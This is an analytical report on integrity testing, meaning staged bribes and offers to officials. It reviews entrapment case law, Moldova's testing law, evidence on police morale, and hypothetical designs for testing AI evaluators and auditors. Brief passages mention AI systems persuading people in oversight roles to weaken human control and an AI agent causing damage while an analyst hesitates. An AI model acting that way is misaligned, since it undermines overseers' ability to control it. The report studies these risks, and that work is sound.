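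In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), federal agents spent more than two years trying to get Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, to order child pornography by post. He had once bought two magazines with pictures of naked boys from a bookshop, when federal law allowed it. The agents found his name on the shop's mailing list and wrote to him, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal. Some of the letters urged him to stand up to censorship. He eventually ordered a magazine, and the agents arrested him when it arrived.

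The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. It held that prosecutors had to prove that Jacobson was disposed to commit the crime before the government first contacted him, and that his earlier, legal purchase was not enough to prove this. The government had sent him letters for 26 months and might have created the disposition itself. But the Court indicated that someone who promptly accepted a simple offer would be unlikely to succeed with this defence. An officer who takes cash at the first opportunity therefore has a much weaker claim of entrapment than an evaluator who gives in after months of friendly messages.

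The Canadian case, *R v Mack* (1988), involved both money and a threat. For about six months, a police informer kept asking Mack, a former drug user, to supply drugs, and Mack repeatedly refused. During a walk in the woods, the informer showed him a gun and said that a person could get lost there. An undercover officer later showed him $50,000 in cash, and Mack obtained the drugs.

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the police may offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime only if they reasonably suspect that person or are carrying out a genuine investigation. Even then, they may not induce the crime. The police had grounds to suspect Mack, but the persistence and the threat went too far, so the Court halted the case. Among other factors, it considered whether an average person in Mack's position, with ordinary strengths and weaknesses, would have given in.

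*R v Looseley* combined two English drug cases. In one, an undercover officer investigating drug dealing around a pub obtained Looseley's phone number there, called him and asked for heroin. Looseley readily sold him some. In the other, officers supplied a man with cheap contraband cigarettes and asked him for heroin. He told them he was not into it, but they kept asking until he found some. The House of Lords dismissed Looseley's appeal, but thought the judge in the other case had been entitled to stop the prosecution.

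The police may generally offer "an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime" as long as they behave as others might in the same circumstances, according to the summary in the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers*. In one example from the judgment, plain-clothes officers hailed a taxi outside the area where its driver was licensed to work, as any passenger might have done.

The fourth case is the closest to an integrity test, because it involved a bribe to a public official. Kęstas Ramanauskas was a Lithuanian prosecutor. An acquaintance introduced him to a man who offered $3,000 for help getting someone acquitted. Ramanauskas said he refused at first and agreed only after the man repeated the offer several times. The man worked for the anti-corruption police, who got permission for an undercover operation only after Ramanauskas had agreed. He then accepted $2,500 in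 two payments, and a court sentenced him to 19 months and six days in prison.

According to HRRS's *Ramanauskas v. Litauen* (2008), a German law journal's edition of the judgment, Lithuania's Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that Ramanauskas could have refused, since the man had made an offer without using threats or blackmail. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008) found that the police had incited the offence, which made the trial unfair. Under its rule, investigators must remain essentially passive and must not exert so much influence that they cause an offence that would not otherwise have happened. If a defendant plausibly claims entrapment, the state must disprove it.

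Lithuania argued that its officer had first approached Ramanauskas on his own private initiative. The Court did not accept that this freed the state of responsibility. HRRS notes that the rule also covers private individuals working under police direction. So a government institute that tested its evaluators could not avoid the rule by hiring a contractor to make the offers.

Ramanauskas became a lawyer and was convicted of bribery again. This time, a prisoner had reported him to the authorities before they told the prisoner what he was allowed to do. Ramanauskas was recorded explaining that judges could be bribed and how much it would cost. According to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR*, the Court found no entrapment.

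In all four cases where the defendant won, the agents either kept going for months or continued after a refusal. Legally, then, the safest integrity test is a single clear offer that the tester drops as soon as the person declines. This limits what the test can show, because a real briber may come back the following week with more money.

### Random virtue testing

In *R v Mack*, the Court also condemned "random virtue-testing", in which the police offer people a chance to commit a crime without any reason to suspect them. It reasoned that this may draw people into crime who would never otherwise have become involved, and that testing citizens' virtue is not a proper use of police power.

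However, the police do not always need to suspect a particular person. If bags keep disappearing from a bus station, the police may leave one there as bait and see who takes it. In *R v Barnes* (1991), an officer in Vancouver asked a man for drugs on little more than a hunch about his appearance. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed this because the police had good reason to suspect drug dealing in that six-block area. In *R v Ahmad* (2020), the Court applied the same idea to telephones. It held that the police need a reasonable suspicion about either the person or the phone number before they offer to buy drugs. An anonymous tip that a number belongs to a dealer is not enough by itself.

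English law is somewhat more flexible. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges in Looseley's case, accepted that suspicion could centre on a place such as a pub, and that random testing might sometimes be the only practical way to police a trade. US federal law generally requires no prior suspicion. Under New York's entrapment statute, merely giving someone an opportunity to offend is not entrapment, which helps explain how the NYPD can run hundreds of random tests a year.

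These rules all concern criminal cases against members of the public. Officials, however, have accepted special duties and powers, and an integrity test may lead only to discipline. Moldova's courts spent years working out how much these differences matter.

### Moldova's testing law in court

Moldova's 2013 law allowed the National Anti-corruption Centre to test almost any public official, and initially required the dismissal of those who took bribes. In June 2014, some members of parliament challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. The Court asked for advice from the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe.

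The Venice Commission's *Amicus Curiae Brief for the Constitutional Court of Moldova* (2014) criticised Moldova's integrity-testing law for not requiring reasonable grounds to test a particular person. The Commission also doubted that a confidential plan approved by the testing agency was enough to authorise undercover work. The law provided that testers committed no crime, but the Commission replied that a tester who uses a false identity to approach a judge for the first time with an apparent bribe is an agent provocateur. It was also concerned about the independence of judges, according to IPN's *Venice Commission offers opinion on integrity testing*.

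Hoppe, advising the Council of Europe that same month, took a more favourable view. He argued that real bribes destroy a judge's independence but fake ones cannot affect it, because they never change the outcome of a trial. He also thought that integrity tests needed fewer safeguards than criminal investigations, because the worst result was a finding that someone was unfit for office, not a prison sentence.

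On 16 April 2015 the Constitutional Court struck down important parts of the law. Its reasoning, as described in CRJM's *Newsletter no 6* (2015), a publication of the Legal Resources Centre from Moldova, largely followed the Venice Commission. The Court held that a failed test had such severe consequences that the guarantees of a criminal trial applied, and the law did not provide them:

- The agency could test people without any prior grounds for thinking they were prone to corruption.
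- The testers had unlimited discretion, and the law allowed them to provoke offences.
- No judge had to authorise the secret recordings.
- Officials could defend themselves only after they had been punished, and without full access to the evidence.
- Dismissal was compulsory, however minor the breach.

The Court also found that the Centre was not independent, because the prime minister proposed the appointment and dismissal of its director. But it did not reject testing altogether. Its president, Alexandru Tănase, said the state could test every public official and that the problems were the method and the choice of agency, according to IPN's *Constitutional Court pronounces on testing of professional integrity of judges*. Cristina Tarna, the Centre's deputy director, replied that the ruling had made the law unworkable. She said officials who had expected to be tested could now sleep peacefully,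 according to IPN's *CC deprived Anticorruption Center of important instrument for preventing corruption, Cristina Tarna*.

The government first tried to solve the problem by calling the process an evaluation of "institutional integrity". The Moldovan organisations CRJM and AGER objected in *Opinie cu privire la proiectul legii pentru modificarea și completarea unor acte* (2015) that the main consequences would still fall on individuals. Under the draft, a judge would approve the general decision to test an institution, but not the choice of people or the confidential plan for each test. Nobody outside the agency could therefore check in advance whether a plan amounted to provocation.

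Moldova's parliament amended the law in 2016. Testing must now start from an identified risk of corruption in an institution, and a judge must authorise it. Prosecutors cannot use the evidence from a failed test in a criminal trial. Institutions must also warn their staff in writing that they may be tested. In March 2016 the Supreme Court gave an official his job back because nobody had told him he might be tested.

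The amended law came before the European Court of Human Rights in *Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025). Ivan Cavca ran a local office of the Environmental Protection Inspectorate, and he seems to have been one of the nine inspectors who failed the tests that a Chişinău court assessed in January 2020. In May 2019 an anonymous caller reported illegal logging. Cavca went to the site and found a man cutting down a tree. The man, an undercover tester, offered him various items to settle the matter informally. Cavca refused and fined him.

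The tester then came to Cavca's office with proof that he had paid. Cavca said he also had to confiscate the chainsaw. The government said that the two men went outside, where Cavca promised to help in future if the tester warned him in advance. The tester asked Cavca whether he needed the chainsaw, and Cavca said yes and showed him a car where he could leave it. Cavca lost his job. He argued that the tester had actively incited him rather than passively observed him, since the video showed the tester offering him brandy, fish, money and finally the chainsaw.

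The European Court held that an integrity test is not entrapment in itself, partly because the people tested faced no criminal liability for what they did. The authorities did not suspect Cavca personally, but the Court considered this less important than it would be in a criminal case. For random tests, the authorities must instead identify and prove a risk of corruption in the group being tested. They had done so here with audit findings, reports by outside organisations and confirmed cases among the inspectorate's staff.

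Cavca still won. Because a failed test can cost someone their job, the Court required strong safeguards in planning, carrying out and evaluating it. The judge who decided that Cavca had failed did not hear from him and gave no reasons for finding that he would have broken the rules without the tester's involvement. Cavca could not appeal, and later courts had to accept the finding. Moldova's own Constitutional Court had ruled against this procedure in December 2021, but only for future cases. The European Court did not decide whether the tester had entrapped Cavca. It awarded him only €1,375 in costs.

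The judgment gives a European government some room to test its AI evaluators at random, but the government would first have to prove a risk in that group. That could be difficult without a known case of bribery, though evidence about the job might be enough. U4 notes that Hungary allows tests based on a post's high corruption risk, without intelligence about the person who holds it. But the European Court has not said whether large financial stakes and conflicts of interest would count as proof when nobody has yet found a corrupt evaluator.

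### Are only targeted tests fair?

A test can be lawful and still be unfair. The philosopher Seumas Miller, in *Corruption and Anti-Corruption in Policing* (2016), argues that targeted integrity tests are morally permissible under three conditions:

1. The testers reasonably suspect the officer, or a group of officers, of the relevant kind of crime.
2. The test offers the kind of opportunity that the suspect ordinarily meets or typically creates.
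3. The inducement is of a kind typically available to the suspect, and one that an ordinary officer could reasonably be expected to resist.

He also assumes that the offence is serious and that no other feasible method would work. Under these conditions, a police force could leave cash in a flat for an officer with a history of theft complaints, but could not offer a year's salary to a randomly chosen officer.

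The first condition is the hardest to apply to bribery. Because few bribes lead to complaints, a careful bribe-taker may never become a suspect. A 2004 United Nations anti-corruption handbook, quoted in the Cavca judgment, gives another argument for random tests. If an agency tests only suspects, a test marks even someone who passes as the subject of an allegation. The handbook therefore describes some random tests as essential.

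A defender of random tests can also point out that officials, unlike members of the public, choose jobs that give them power over others. It may be reasonable to expect them to accept more scrutiny in return, particularly if they know about the tests when they take the job. This is a good argument for testing them with ordinary temptations. It does not justify every kind of pressure, since someone who agrees to an occasional test has not agreed to months of manipulation.

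Hoppe takes a middle position. A 2010 survey had found that more than a quarter of Moldovans experienced bribery in public administration, and he thought this gave enough reason to suspect officials whom nobody had yet identified. His argument is strong for a traffic police force with a long record of bribery, but it would be much weaker for a new institute with 100 evaluators and no known cases.

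Mandić and Djordjević raise a different problem with targeted tests, the kind Miller prefers. They argue that a targeted test is essentially an undercover criminal investigation of police officers, run by the police's internal investigators or an anti-corruption agency, and should be subject to the same legal controls. Otherwise, an agency could call an investigation a "test" to avoid asking a court for permission. The case for letting targeted tests go further than random ones depends on real suspicion, so somebody outside the agency should check that the suspicion exists.

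### When the employer is a private company

Entrapment law mainly protects people from the state. 25 Bedford Row's *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process* points out that the reasoning in Looseley's case concentrates on state agencies rather than private individuals. English courts have not ruled out a similar remedy for traps set by private individuals. In *R v TL* (2018), a group had posed as a child online to catch sex offenders. The Court of Appeal accepted that very serious misconduct by a private person could justify halting a prosecution, but it allowed this one to continue.

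An AI company that tested its own staff would usually want to discipline or dismiss those who failed, not prosecute them, so the main limits would come from employment, privacy and data protection law. In much of the United States, a private employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid, so an employee who failed an unfair test might have little protection.

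The recording could cause more trouble than the dismissal. Hoppe notes that some US states, such as Georgia, allow secret recording of a phone call if one participant consents, while others, such as Massachusetts, do not. California, where many AI companies are based, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. A tester in San Francisco who secretly recorded a phone call offering a fake job could be committing a crime. Making the offer by email would avoid that problem because the email itself is a record.

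European employees have more protection. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager installed hidden cameras after monthly losses rose to more than €24,000. The recordings showed staff stealing, and the company dismissed 14 people. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 14 votes to three that the filming did not violate their privacy. It emphasised that the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct and that the losses were large, but warned that the slightest suspicion would not justify secret filming.

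Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act similarly allows an employer to process an employee's data to detect crimes only if documented facts give reason to suspect that person. The processing must also be necessary and proportionate. A company that hid cash and a camera in every safety researcher's office would struggle to meet this standard. If the company has a works council, which represents employees, the council also has a say in the use of technical devices to monitor them.

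A court may admit evidence even if collecting it broke privacy law. In *Jones v University of Warwick* (2003), described by Hoppe, an investigator posed as a market researcher to enter the home of a woman who had claimed compensation for an injury, and secretly filmed her there. The English court admitted the film. An AI company might therefore win a dispute over a dismissal with evidence it should not have collected, and still face a claim for how it collected it.

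The choice of target is also easier to abuse in private tests. A government agency in Europe may have to persuade a judge that a group is at risk of corruption before testing it, but a company's managers can often choose a target themselves. If they picked a researcher because she had objected to a release, entrapment law would do little for her, since she may never see a criminal court. She would have to rely on whatever protection the law gives employees who raise concerns.

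### Offers too large to test

If an evaluator's report could delay a product worth billions, a company could pay her $5 million and still profit. Her employer would learn little about this danger by offering her $500.

But a very large offer makes a test look like entrapment. The House of Lords gives the example of an undercover officer who badgers a vulnerable addict for drugs in return for "excessive and ever increasing amounts of money", and calls the result "state-created crime". Lord Nicholls added that a court would be more likely to find that the police had gone too far if the inducement was larger or the approach more persistent. The UN handbook advises that the temptation should not be "extreme and unreasonable".

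These limits make sense if the purpose is to punish. Someone who accepts $5 million from a tester might never have received such an offer in her career, and might have refused every smaller one. Her failure shows that she would take a large enough bribe, but the same may be true of many people who will never be offered one.

One reply is that an opportunity should be judged against those the person meets in their real work. If AI companies offered evaluators millions, a test offering millions would be realistic and might satisfy Miller's requirement that the inducement be typically available. Large salaries and share grants are already normal in the industry, so a test offering a lucrative job would be easier to defend than one offering a large sum in cash.

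The offer would also have to be one that an ordinary person could "reasonably be expected to resist", and "expected" is ambiguous. It may mean that most people would probably refuse, or that we are entitled to demand that they refuse. We demand that a judge refuse $5 million to free a murderer, even if we are unsure how many judges would. The second meaning would allow tests with larger offers, particularly for people whose decisions could affect public safety. But courts applying entrapment rules also consider the pressure on the defendant, and in *R v Mack* the court asked what an average person would do, so an employer should not count on a court to hold its staff to the second, stricter standard.

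Threats are even harder to justify. The threat was one of the main reasons Mack won, and a person who gives in to a serious enough threat may have a separate defence of duress. Testing whether an evaluator would give in to blackmail means frightening her, and punishing her afterwards would be hard to defend. The entrapment rules therefore discourage punishing people who give in to very large offers or threats, the two situations that the police evidence covers least.

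Punishment might not achieve much anyway. Suppose one of an institute's 100 evaluators would accept $10,000 and 30 would accept $5 million. Dismissing the one might make the institute safer, but dismissing all 30 probably would not, because about 30% of their replacements would presumably accept the same offer. The $5 million test would have revealed a weakness in the job, and the institute would do better to make sure that no single evaluator could deliver what a briber wanted.

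### Testing without punishment

This suggests treating a test with a very large offer as a diagnosis. The institute would use the results to change its procedures, not to discipline anyone. The idea has some legal support. The European Court of Human Rights decided that Moldova's tests were not incitement to commit an offence, partly because they carried no criminal liability. It also described such testing as a way to measure how corruptible a group is.

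Moldova separated the tests from criminal punishment but not from other penalties. Cavca lost his job and could not return to public service for five years. The testing agencies also keep a record of people who fail. Public employers can consult it for up to five years after a breach of the anti-corruption rules and for one year after a failure to report. For the person concerned, this is a penalty whatever the law calls it. Separating the tests from all punishment would mean no dismissal, no mark on a personnel file and no effect on promotion. The safest way to ensure this would be to report only group results and delete the names.

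Anonymity would make the programme a weaker deterrent, because it would remove the threat of dismissal. The programme would also need a rule for serious crimes that testers discovered by accident. For example, an evaluator might reply to a fake offer by mentioning that another company already pays her. Hoppe thinks evidence of other serious crimes found during a test could be used, and recommends a law that explicitly allows this. An institute could make the same exception, but it would have to tell staff in advance that its promise not to punish them had limits.

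Removing punishment would not make the test harmless. The tester would still deceive people and might record private conversations. Someone who accepted the money would also learn something painful about herself from a situation her employer had invented. Telling staff in advance about such tests would make the tests fairer, but it would not mean that staff had consented to a particular offer or threat.

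The hardest objection is about what the employer should do with the result. Suppose the institute learns that an evaluator who is about to assess a powerful new model would suppress a dangerous finding for $5 million. Quietly moving her to other work would punish her for failing a test that was supposed to have no consequences, but leaving her in place would mean knowingly relying on someone who might take a bribe. If the institute deleted the names from the test results, it would avoid this decision, but she would still be assessing the model.

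## What do integrity tests do to morale and to the work?

Even a lawful test that leads to no punishment can make honest staff feel that their employer distrusts them. Most police officers seem to accept targeted tests, but they are divided over random ones. It is much less clear whether testing makes people worse at their jobs, because nearly all the evidence is opinion. No study seems to have compared arrests, response times or resignations before and after a police force began testing.

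### What New York's officers thought

The most detailed evidence on attitudes comes from the NYPD Internal Affairs Bureau, which held 23 focus groups with more than 300 officers between August and December 1993. For 20 of the groups, a computer picked the participants at random from officers with similar ranks and jobs. Note-takers recorded no names, and participants checked the notes after each session. The bureau's report later became an exhibit in a lawsuit against the city.

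| Group | Targeted tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups | Widely accepted | Divided, with a majority in favour |
| Captains | Almost all in favour | Almost all in favour |
| Policewomen's Endowment Association | In favour, if the tests avoid petty issues | In favour, on the same condition |
| Guardians Association (Black officers) | Useful for specific allegations | Only two participants in favour |

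Officers who disliked random tests called them insulting, worried about entrapment, or complained that false calls took them off patrol. Most of them still accepted testing as a "necessary evil".

Officers could accept random tests in principle without trusting Internal Affairs to run them fairly. Few officers trusted the random tests, according to the report's summary, and they told stories of colleagues punished for minor paperwork errors. Some of this resentment may have come from rumour, since the department had no record of many of the tests that officers described. Everyone in the Guardians group worried that the bureau could use either kind of test to single out minority officers. Calling a test "random" will not reassure people who suspect this unless somebody they trust can check how the testers chose their subjects.

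Every group supported random drug tests and generally wanted more of them, so officers accepted some checks on people who were not under suspicion. A drug test involves no deception and looks for something nearly all officers condemned. An integrity test deceives the officer and may catch a mistake instead of a crime. New York's later tests mostly found procedural failures, which officers thought Internal Affairs should ignore.

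Because the interviewers worked for Internal Affairs, some officers may have overstated their support. But the officers also told them that the bureau's investigators were inexperienced and obsessed with petty infractions, which suggests that they felt free to criticise. A bigger problem is that the officers spoke before the Mollen Commission reported in 1994, so their views may not apply to the programme that followed.

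Two Australian surveys also found support for targeted tests. *Senior police managers' views on integrity testing, and drug and alcohol testing* (Prenzler, 2006) surveyed 114 senior managers, most of them Australian, at an executive training course. For serious cases, they strongly supported targeted tests and moderately supported random ones. For less serious misconduct, they were divided about both. These managers were probably more likely to order a test than to face one. According to U4, Miller (2010) surveyed officers in Victoria Police and found generally high acceptance of targeted tests. U4 doesn't give the number of officers or the percentages.

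### Australia's argument about morale

U4 also writes, incorrectly, that the Australian Federal Police had experience of both kinds of test and found that random ones could harm culture, morale and productivity. The Parliament of Australia inquiry noted in 2011 that no testing programme yet existed for national law enforcement officers. Elsa Sengstock, a federal police official, told the inquiry that the force had reviewed academic work on testing several years earlier. The review suggested that random tests could damage morale, but she understood that it was "not particularly broad or deep". The force had also discussed testing with other police agencies, including some that ran targeted tests.

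Western Australia's police were less worried. Detective Superintendent Tony Flack, who ran their internal affairs unit, told the Parliament of Australia committee that officers would complain about random tests at first and then "get over it". He distinguished daily morale, which can fall after an argument at home, from an officer's commitment to the profession, which he expected neither random nor targeted tests to change. But his force ran only targeted tests, so his view of random ones was also a prediction. In his experience, morale in an office suffered briefly when a test uncovered a problem there.

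The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Allan Asher, also expected staff to resist the tests at first, then accept them as a way to control corrupt colleagues. He based this on his understanding of forces overseas. The New York focus groups partly support him. About two decades after testing began there, most officers accepted it, but many still distrusted the people who ran it.

The strongest opposition came from the unions. Jim Torr of the Australian Federal Police Association asked how a profession that depends on trust could set up a system that shows its members they are not trusted. His association also cited Mick Palmer, a former federal police commissioner, who had warned that the tests would anger the rank and file and destroy good parts of police culture along with the bad. The Police Federation of Australia, which represented 55,000 officers, supported the association.

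The association did not oppose every intrusive check. It had helped design the force's drug testing programme, and Torr said it would respond if somebody showed that integrity tests were needed. If parliament introduced them anyway, the association wanted them limited to serious corruption, with each test approved by the independent Integrity Commissioner and regular reports to parliament. Torr was particularly concerned that managers might test the same officer repeatedly until he failed, or use a test to get rid of a junior whistleblower.

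These conditions suggest that some of the expected harm depends on who controls the tests. The Ombudsman and the association disagreed about who should. The Ombudsman thought staff would unite against an outside tester, while an agency that tested its own people would show them it did not tolerate corruption. Torr replied that he had never seen federal police investigators lack enthusiasm for investigating colleagues. Neither man offered a comparison of internal and external testing.

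The association later asked for an annual statement on how testing affected the people tested, according to a Parliament of Australia committee that examined a bill on integrity testing. The Attorney-General's Department replied that reporting on individual officers raised other concerns. Such a statement could have provided some evidence about morale, instead of only predictions.

### How testing might harm the work

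Integrity tests could make officers stop trusting each other. Some members of the New York focus groups said the tests made officers suspicious of colleagues and hindered their work, while others said the tests kept everyone alert. These are first-hand accounts, but the bureau did not count how many officers held each view or check whether their work had changed.

Integrity tests may also make officers distrust the public. Jonathan Hunt-Sharman, the national president of Torr's association, argued that staged events leave police unsure what is real. The NYPD wants its officers to suspect that anybody could be a tester, so some of this distrust is intended. It could help the public, because an officer who thinks a rude motorist may be a tester has a reason to stay polite. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in either direction.

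Integrity tests may also harm the work by making officers hesitant. Hunt-Sharman said that testing would make investigators more cautious. U4 cites a 2016 study by Hac reporting that some New York officers became "paranoid" about handling valuables, and infers that constant fear of a test could interfere with ordinary duties. U4 does not say how many officers were affected or what they did differently. Departments want some kinds of caution, such as counting a prisoner's cash twice, but they do not want officers to avoid searching a room because there is jewellery in it.

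The evidence is slightly better for defensive reporting, which means reporting something mainly to protect oneself in case it is a test. Flack said several officers had reported strange events because they suspected a test, though his unit was not running one. He was describing real reports, but did not say how many there were or how long his staff spent on them. He considered them a success because the officers reported early and openly.

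Such suspicions can outlast the tests that caused them. In 2011 the committee's chair, Melissa Parke, said the NYPD had told her that officers still believed a wallet handed in at a police station was a test, although the department had not used that scenario for years. This belief may deter misconduct, but it also means a department cannot end a test's side effects just by dropping the test.

Testing leads to some resignations, though the known cases involve people who failed a test. Flack called it "a very good win" when an officer resigned during the interview after a test, because the force could remove someone whose misconduct it could prove but might not be able to prosecute. He gave no figures. Honest officers might leave because they resent the tests, but none of the witnesses gave an example, and there seems to be no data on this.

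Testing also takes staff and money from other work. The federal police estimated that a dedicated internal unit would cost 8 million Australian dollars, although Assistant Commissioner Leanne Close said this was probably the worst case. Western Australia avoided some of the cost by giving the work to covert investigators who had other duties, according to the Parliament of Australia inquiry.

### Limiting the harm

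Western Australia's police tell recruits that the force can run integrity tests, and every officer can read the policy. Announcing a programme seems fairer than letting staff discover it after a colleague fails, but it does not remove the worry. Robert Sutton of the state's Corruption and Crime Commission argued that a test which an officer passes without noticing cannot affect morale. That is true of the individual test, but the programme can still affect morale because officers can worry about tests they never face. New York's officers greatly overestimated the number of tests and may have been more anxious as a result.

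An agency can also limit testing to posts where corruption is most likely or would do the most damage. Flack thought officers would judge a random programme by whether it focused on the areas of highest risk or served as a cover for malice. The Parliament of Australia inquiry recommended starting with law enforcement agencies instead of the whole public service. Australia's Department of Home Affairs tells its investigators to consider a test's possible negative effects, including excessive intrusion into privacy, before deciding to run it. These limits expose fewer people to testing, but those still subject to it may feel singled out.

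Some agencies use test results to improve training. In New South Wales, the tests revealed management problems, and the force responded with a regional training programme for managers. KPMG thought New York's random tests could be a significant source of ideas for training, but found that the department had no system for recording or tracking the training needs they revealed. Staff may resent a test less if it leads to better training, but the evidence from these two forces does not show whether morale improved.

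New York's focus groups wanted the department to tell officers when they passed a test and to record the pass in their files. The Policewomen's Endowment Association thought this would balance the mostly negative information already there. Captains disagreed about tangible rewards but objected less to a note in the file. A decade later, the department still preferred to keep passes secret.

The Kenya Revenue Authority goes much further, offering faster promotions and high-profile cases. U4 suggests that such benefits might make testing more acceptable in customs agencies where morale is already low, but it offers no evidence that they have improved morale in Kenya.

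The Kenyan approach also has a serious drawback, because an agency that gives sensitive cases to officers who pass may give some to officers who recognised the test. Officers may also resent losing a promotion to a colleague who happened to be tested when they were not. Thanking officers privately would avoid both problems but still reveal the scenario, so the agency could wait until it had stopped using that scenario.

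### A fake holiday bonus

Staff can resent a test because of what it offers them. On 14 December 2020 hundreds of employees at the web company GoDaddy received a simulated phishing email promising a $650 bonus in place of the annual holiday party. The Copper Courier reported that the email thanked them for a record year and asked them to fill in their details by that Friday. About 500 people failed the test.

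According to NDTV, GoDaddy apologised, saying that some employees were upset and considered the email insensitive. It defended the test as similar to real attacks, but said it needed to be more sensitive. There is no record of how many employees were upset or whether any left, so the case shows only that a test can anger employees enough that their employer apologises.

The employees had done nothing dishonest by wanting a bonus, so they deserve more sympathy than someone who takes a bribe from a tester. But an integrity test can also raise the hopes of honest people. Suppose a tester offers an evaluator a well-paid job and, a week later, asks her to leave out a finding. She refuses, reports the offer and passes the test. She may still have spent that week planning a move to another city. The tester could spare her this by stating the improper condition at the start, though a real briber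 might well wait to mention it.

### What testing might cost an AI institute

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI overseers about integrity tests. Evaluators might accept them more readily than police officers do, because their job is to check things that other people would prefer them to take on trust. They might also respond as Torr did and ask why the tests are needed. An employer would struggle to answer that without a documented case of an evaluator taking a bribe.

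A rough calculation shows how much staff time unnecessary reports might take. Suppose a government institute has 100 evaluators, and each has two useful conversations a week with people at AI companies. That makes 10,000 conversations over 50 working weeks. If evaluators reported 2% of these honest conversations as suspicious once the institute announced integrity tests, it would receive 200 unnecessary reports a year. At two hours each, resolving them would take 400 hours, less than a quarter of one person's working year.

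The institute could lose more work if a single evaluator resigned because of the tests. If it needed six months to replace her, it would lose about 900 hours. The loss might be greater, because few people know how to test whether a model would help with biological weapons, for example, and AI companies want to hire the same people. These assumptions could easily be wrong, but they suggest the institute should worry more about driving people away than about paperwork.

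The damage to candid contact is harder to measure in hours and may matter more. Over lunch, an engineer at an AI company might tell an evaluator that a model behaved oddly during training, a lead that appears in no official document. If the evaluator reports the lunch invitation as a possible trap and the engineer finds out, the engineer will probably send the next answer through the company's lawyers. The institute would then have a better record of the conversation but might learn much less from it. Police officers can be wary of a stranger they will never meet again, but evaluators rely on a few important contacts and may have to work for years with someone they have offended.

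Companies have good reasons to invite evaluators to meetings, praise their work and ask whether they would consider a job, but these approaches can also look like the start of a bribe. Evaluators who treated them all as traps would be harder to corrupt but harder to work with. The institute could reduce the problem by testing only with offers clearly made in exchange for a wrong decision, and telling staff that they need not report ordinary friendliness.

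If one evaluator in a small team of eight accepted a tester's offer, her colleagues might have to recheck her past work while wondering whether the institute would test them next. The whole team could then experience the short-term fall in morale that Flack described in a police office, in the middle of an important evaluation.

The drawbacks would be different for other overseers. An operator who checks a system's rankings of loan applicants may never speak to its developer, so there is little candid contact to lose. A security analyst who responds to alerts about an AI agent may have to act within minutes. If she stops to consider whether an alert is a test, the agent has more time to do damage.

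An institute could measure some of these effects by collecting data for several months before it announces the tests, and again a year later. It could count informal contacts with developers, resignations and reports of suspicious approaches, and survey staff anonymously. With only 100 staff, it might miss a modest rise in resignations, but it would easily see a large fall in informal contacts.

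## How could AI overseers be tested?

No AI company, evaluation institute or regulator appears to have published a programme of integrity tests for AI overseers. Police forces keep most details of their integrity tests secret, and some of these organisations may also be running tests privately. The two designs described here are therefore hypothetical.

The closest published recommendation is in a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The report describes five levels of security. Level 4, which aims to stop most operations by leading state hackers, includes "occasional employee integrity testing". The two-sentence entry does not specify whether this means staged offers, questionnaires or something else. It describes the predictive reliability of different tests as unclear, but adds that some have deterred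 misconduct. Level 3 includes something closer to a police test, in which the security team preferably stages attacks to check whether employees report them.

These measures are meant to stop thieves. RAND's tests might not reveal an employee who would never copy a model for a foreign spy but might soften a finding to help her own company. A 2026 RAND report on protecting research ideas builds on the same list. Its experts ranked approaches to staff, including bribery, extortion and coaxing people into careless talk, as the highest-priority threat. The report adds spot checks on desks and devices, but no staged offers.

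Papers on oversight itself propose other approaches. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats bribery and coercion as attacks on oversight and recommends training, role-play and rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) proposes measuring how easily AI systems could persuade people in oversight roles to make decisions that weaken human control.

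### What carries over from police tests

Police integrity tests suit situations in which the person knows that the act is wrong. An auditor offered a better job to soften a finding is in much the same position as a traffic officer offered $50 to drop a fine. Both can understand the offer without any technical skill, so staging one can show how they respond.

Persuasion and deception differ from offers and pressure because being fooled is not a failure of integrity. Levy and colleagues leave incentives out of their study for a related reason. They argue that incentives and persuasion need different methods, because an incentive changes a person's situation while persuasion changes what she believes about it.

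The better way to study persuasion is an experiment with volunteers. They would know that some of the AI assistants might mislead them, but not which ones. Half would work with an assistant that argues for the right answer and half with one that argues for a wrong answer. The researchers would score each group as a whole, not each person. If 4 of 20 people decided wrongly with the honest assistant and 11 of 20 with the misleading one, the misleading assistant would have raised the error rate by 35 percentage points. The researchers could also count how many people became suspicious.

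Such an experiment would probably understate the danger, because volunteers who expect a trick are more alert than people doing their ordinary work. Levy and colleagues point out that recruitment would also be difficult, since staff at leading AI companies are in high demand. Those running the experiment would then have to correct any false beliefs they had given the volunteers.

Threats fit the police model in principle, since the person knows that giving in is wrong, but a realistic blackmail test would do real harm. A milder test might be acceptable, such as having a tester pose as a company manager and tell an evaluator that he will complain to her director unless she drops a finding. Evaluators may hear things like this in ordinary work, so the test should not frighten them much. It would show whether they report pressure, but it would reveal little about how they would respond to a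 threat to publish their private messages. For that kind of threat, an institute could hold an announced role-play and check whether people know whom to call.

Even for offers, testers can't copy a police scenario directly, because people can honestly disagree more about how to word a finding than about how to count cash. A fair test therefore needs a duty with a clear right answer, and the testers need to write that answer down before they start.

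### A job offer for an auditor

Suppose a firm employs 40 auditors to check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. One of them has drafted a finding that a company released a model without running a required test. The company's logs settle the matter, so no honest auditor could conclude that it had complied. The test would then run as follows:

1. An outside panel approves a written plan containing the exact offer, the reason for testing this group and an end date. It then picks names by lottery from the auditors who have a suitable finding.
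2. A second auditor, who knows about the test, keeps a copy of the draft. The firm sends nothing to the audited company until the test ends, so a failure cannot damage a real audit.
3. A tester posing as a recruiter emails the auditor about a job at an unnamed AI company, at 20% more than her current salary. The same message says that the client will confirm the offer only if she rewrites the finding as a delay in paperwork.
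4. The tester stops if she refuses or if five working days pass without an answer. He answers questions from a script and never raises the offer.
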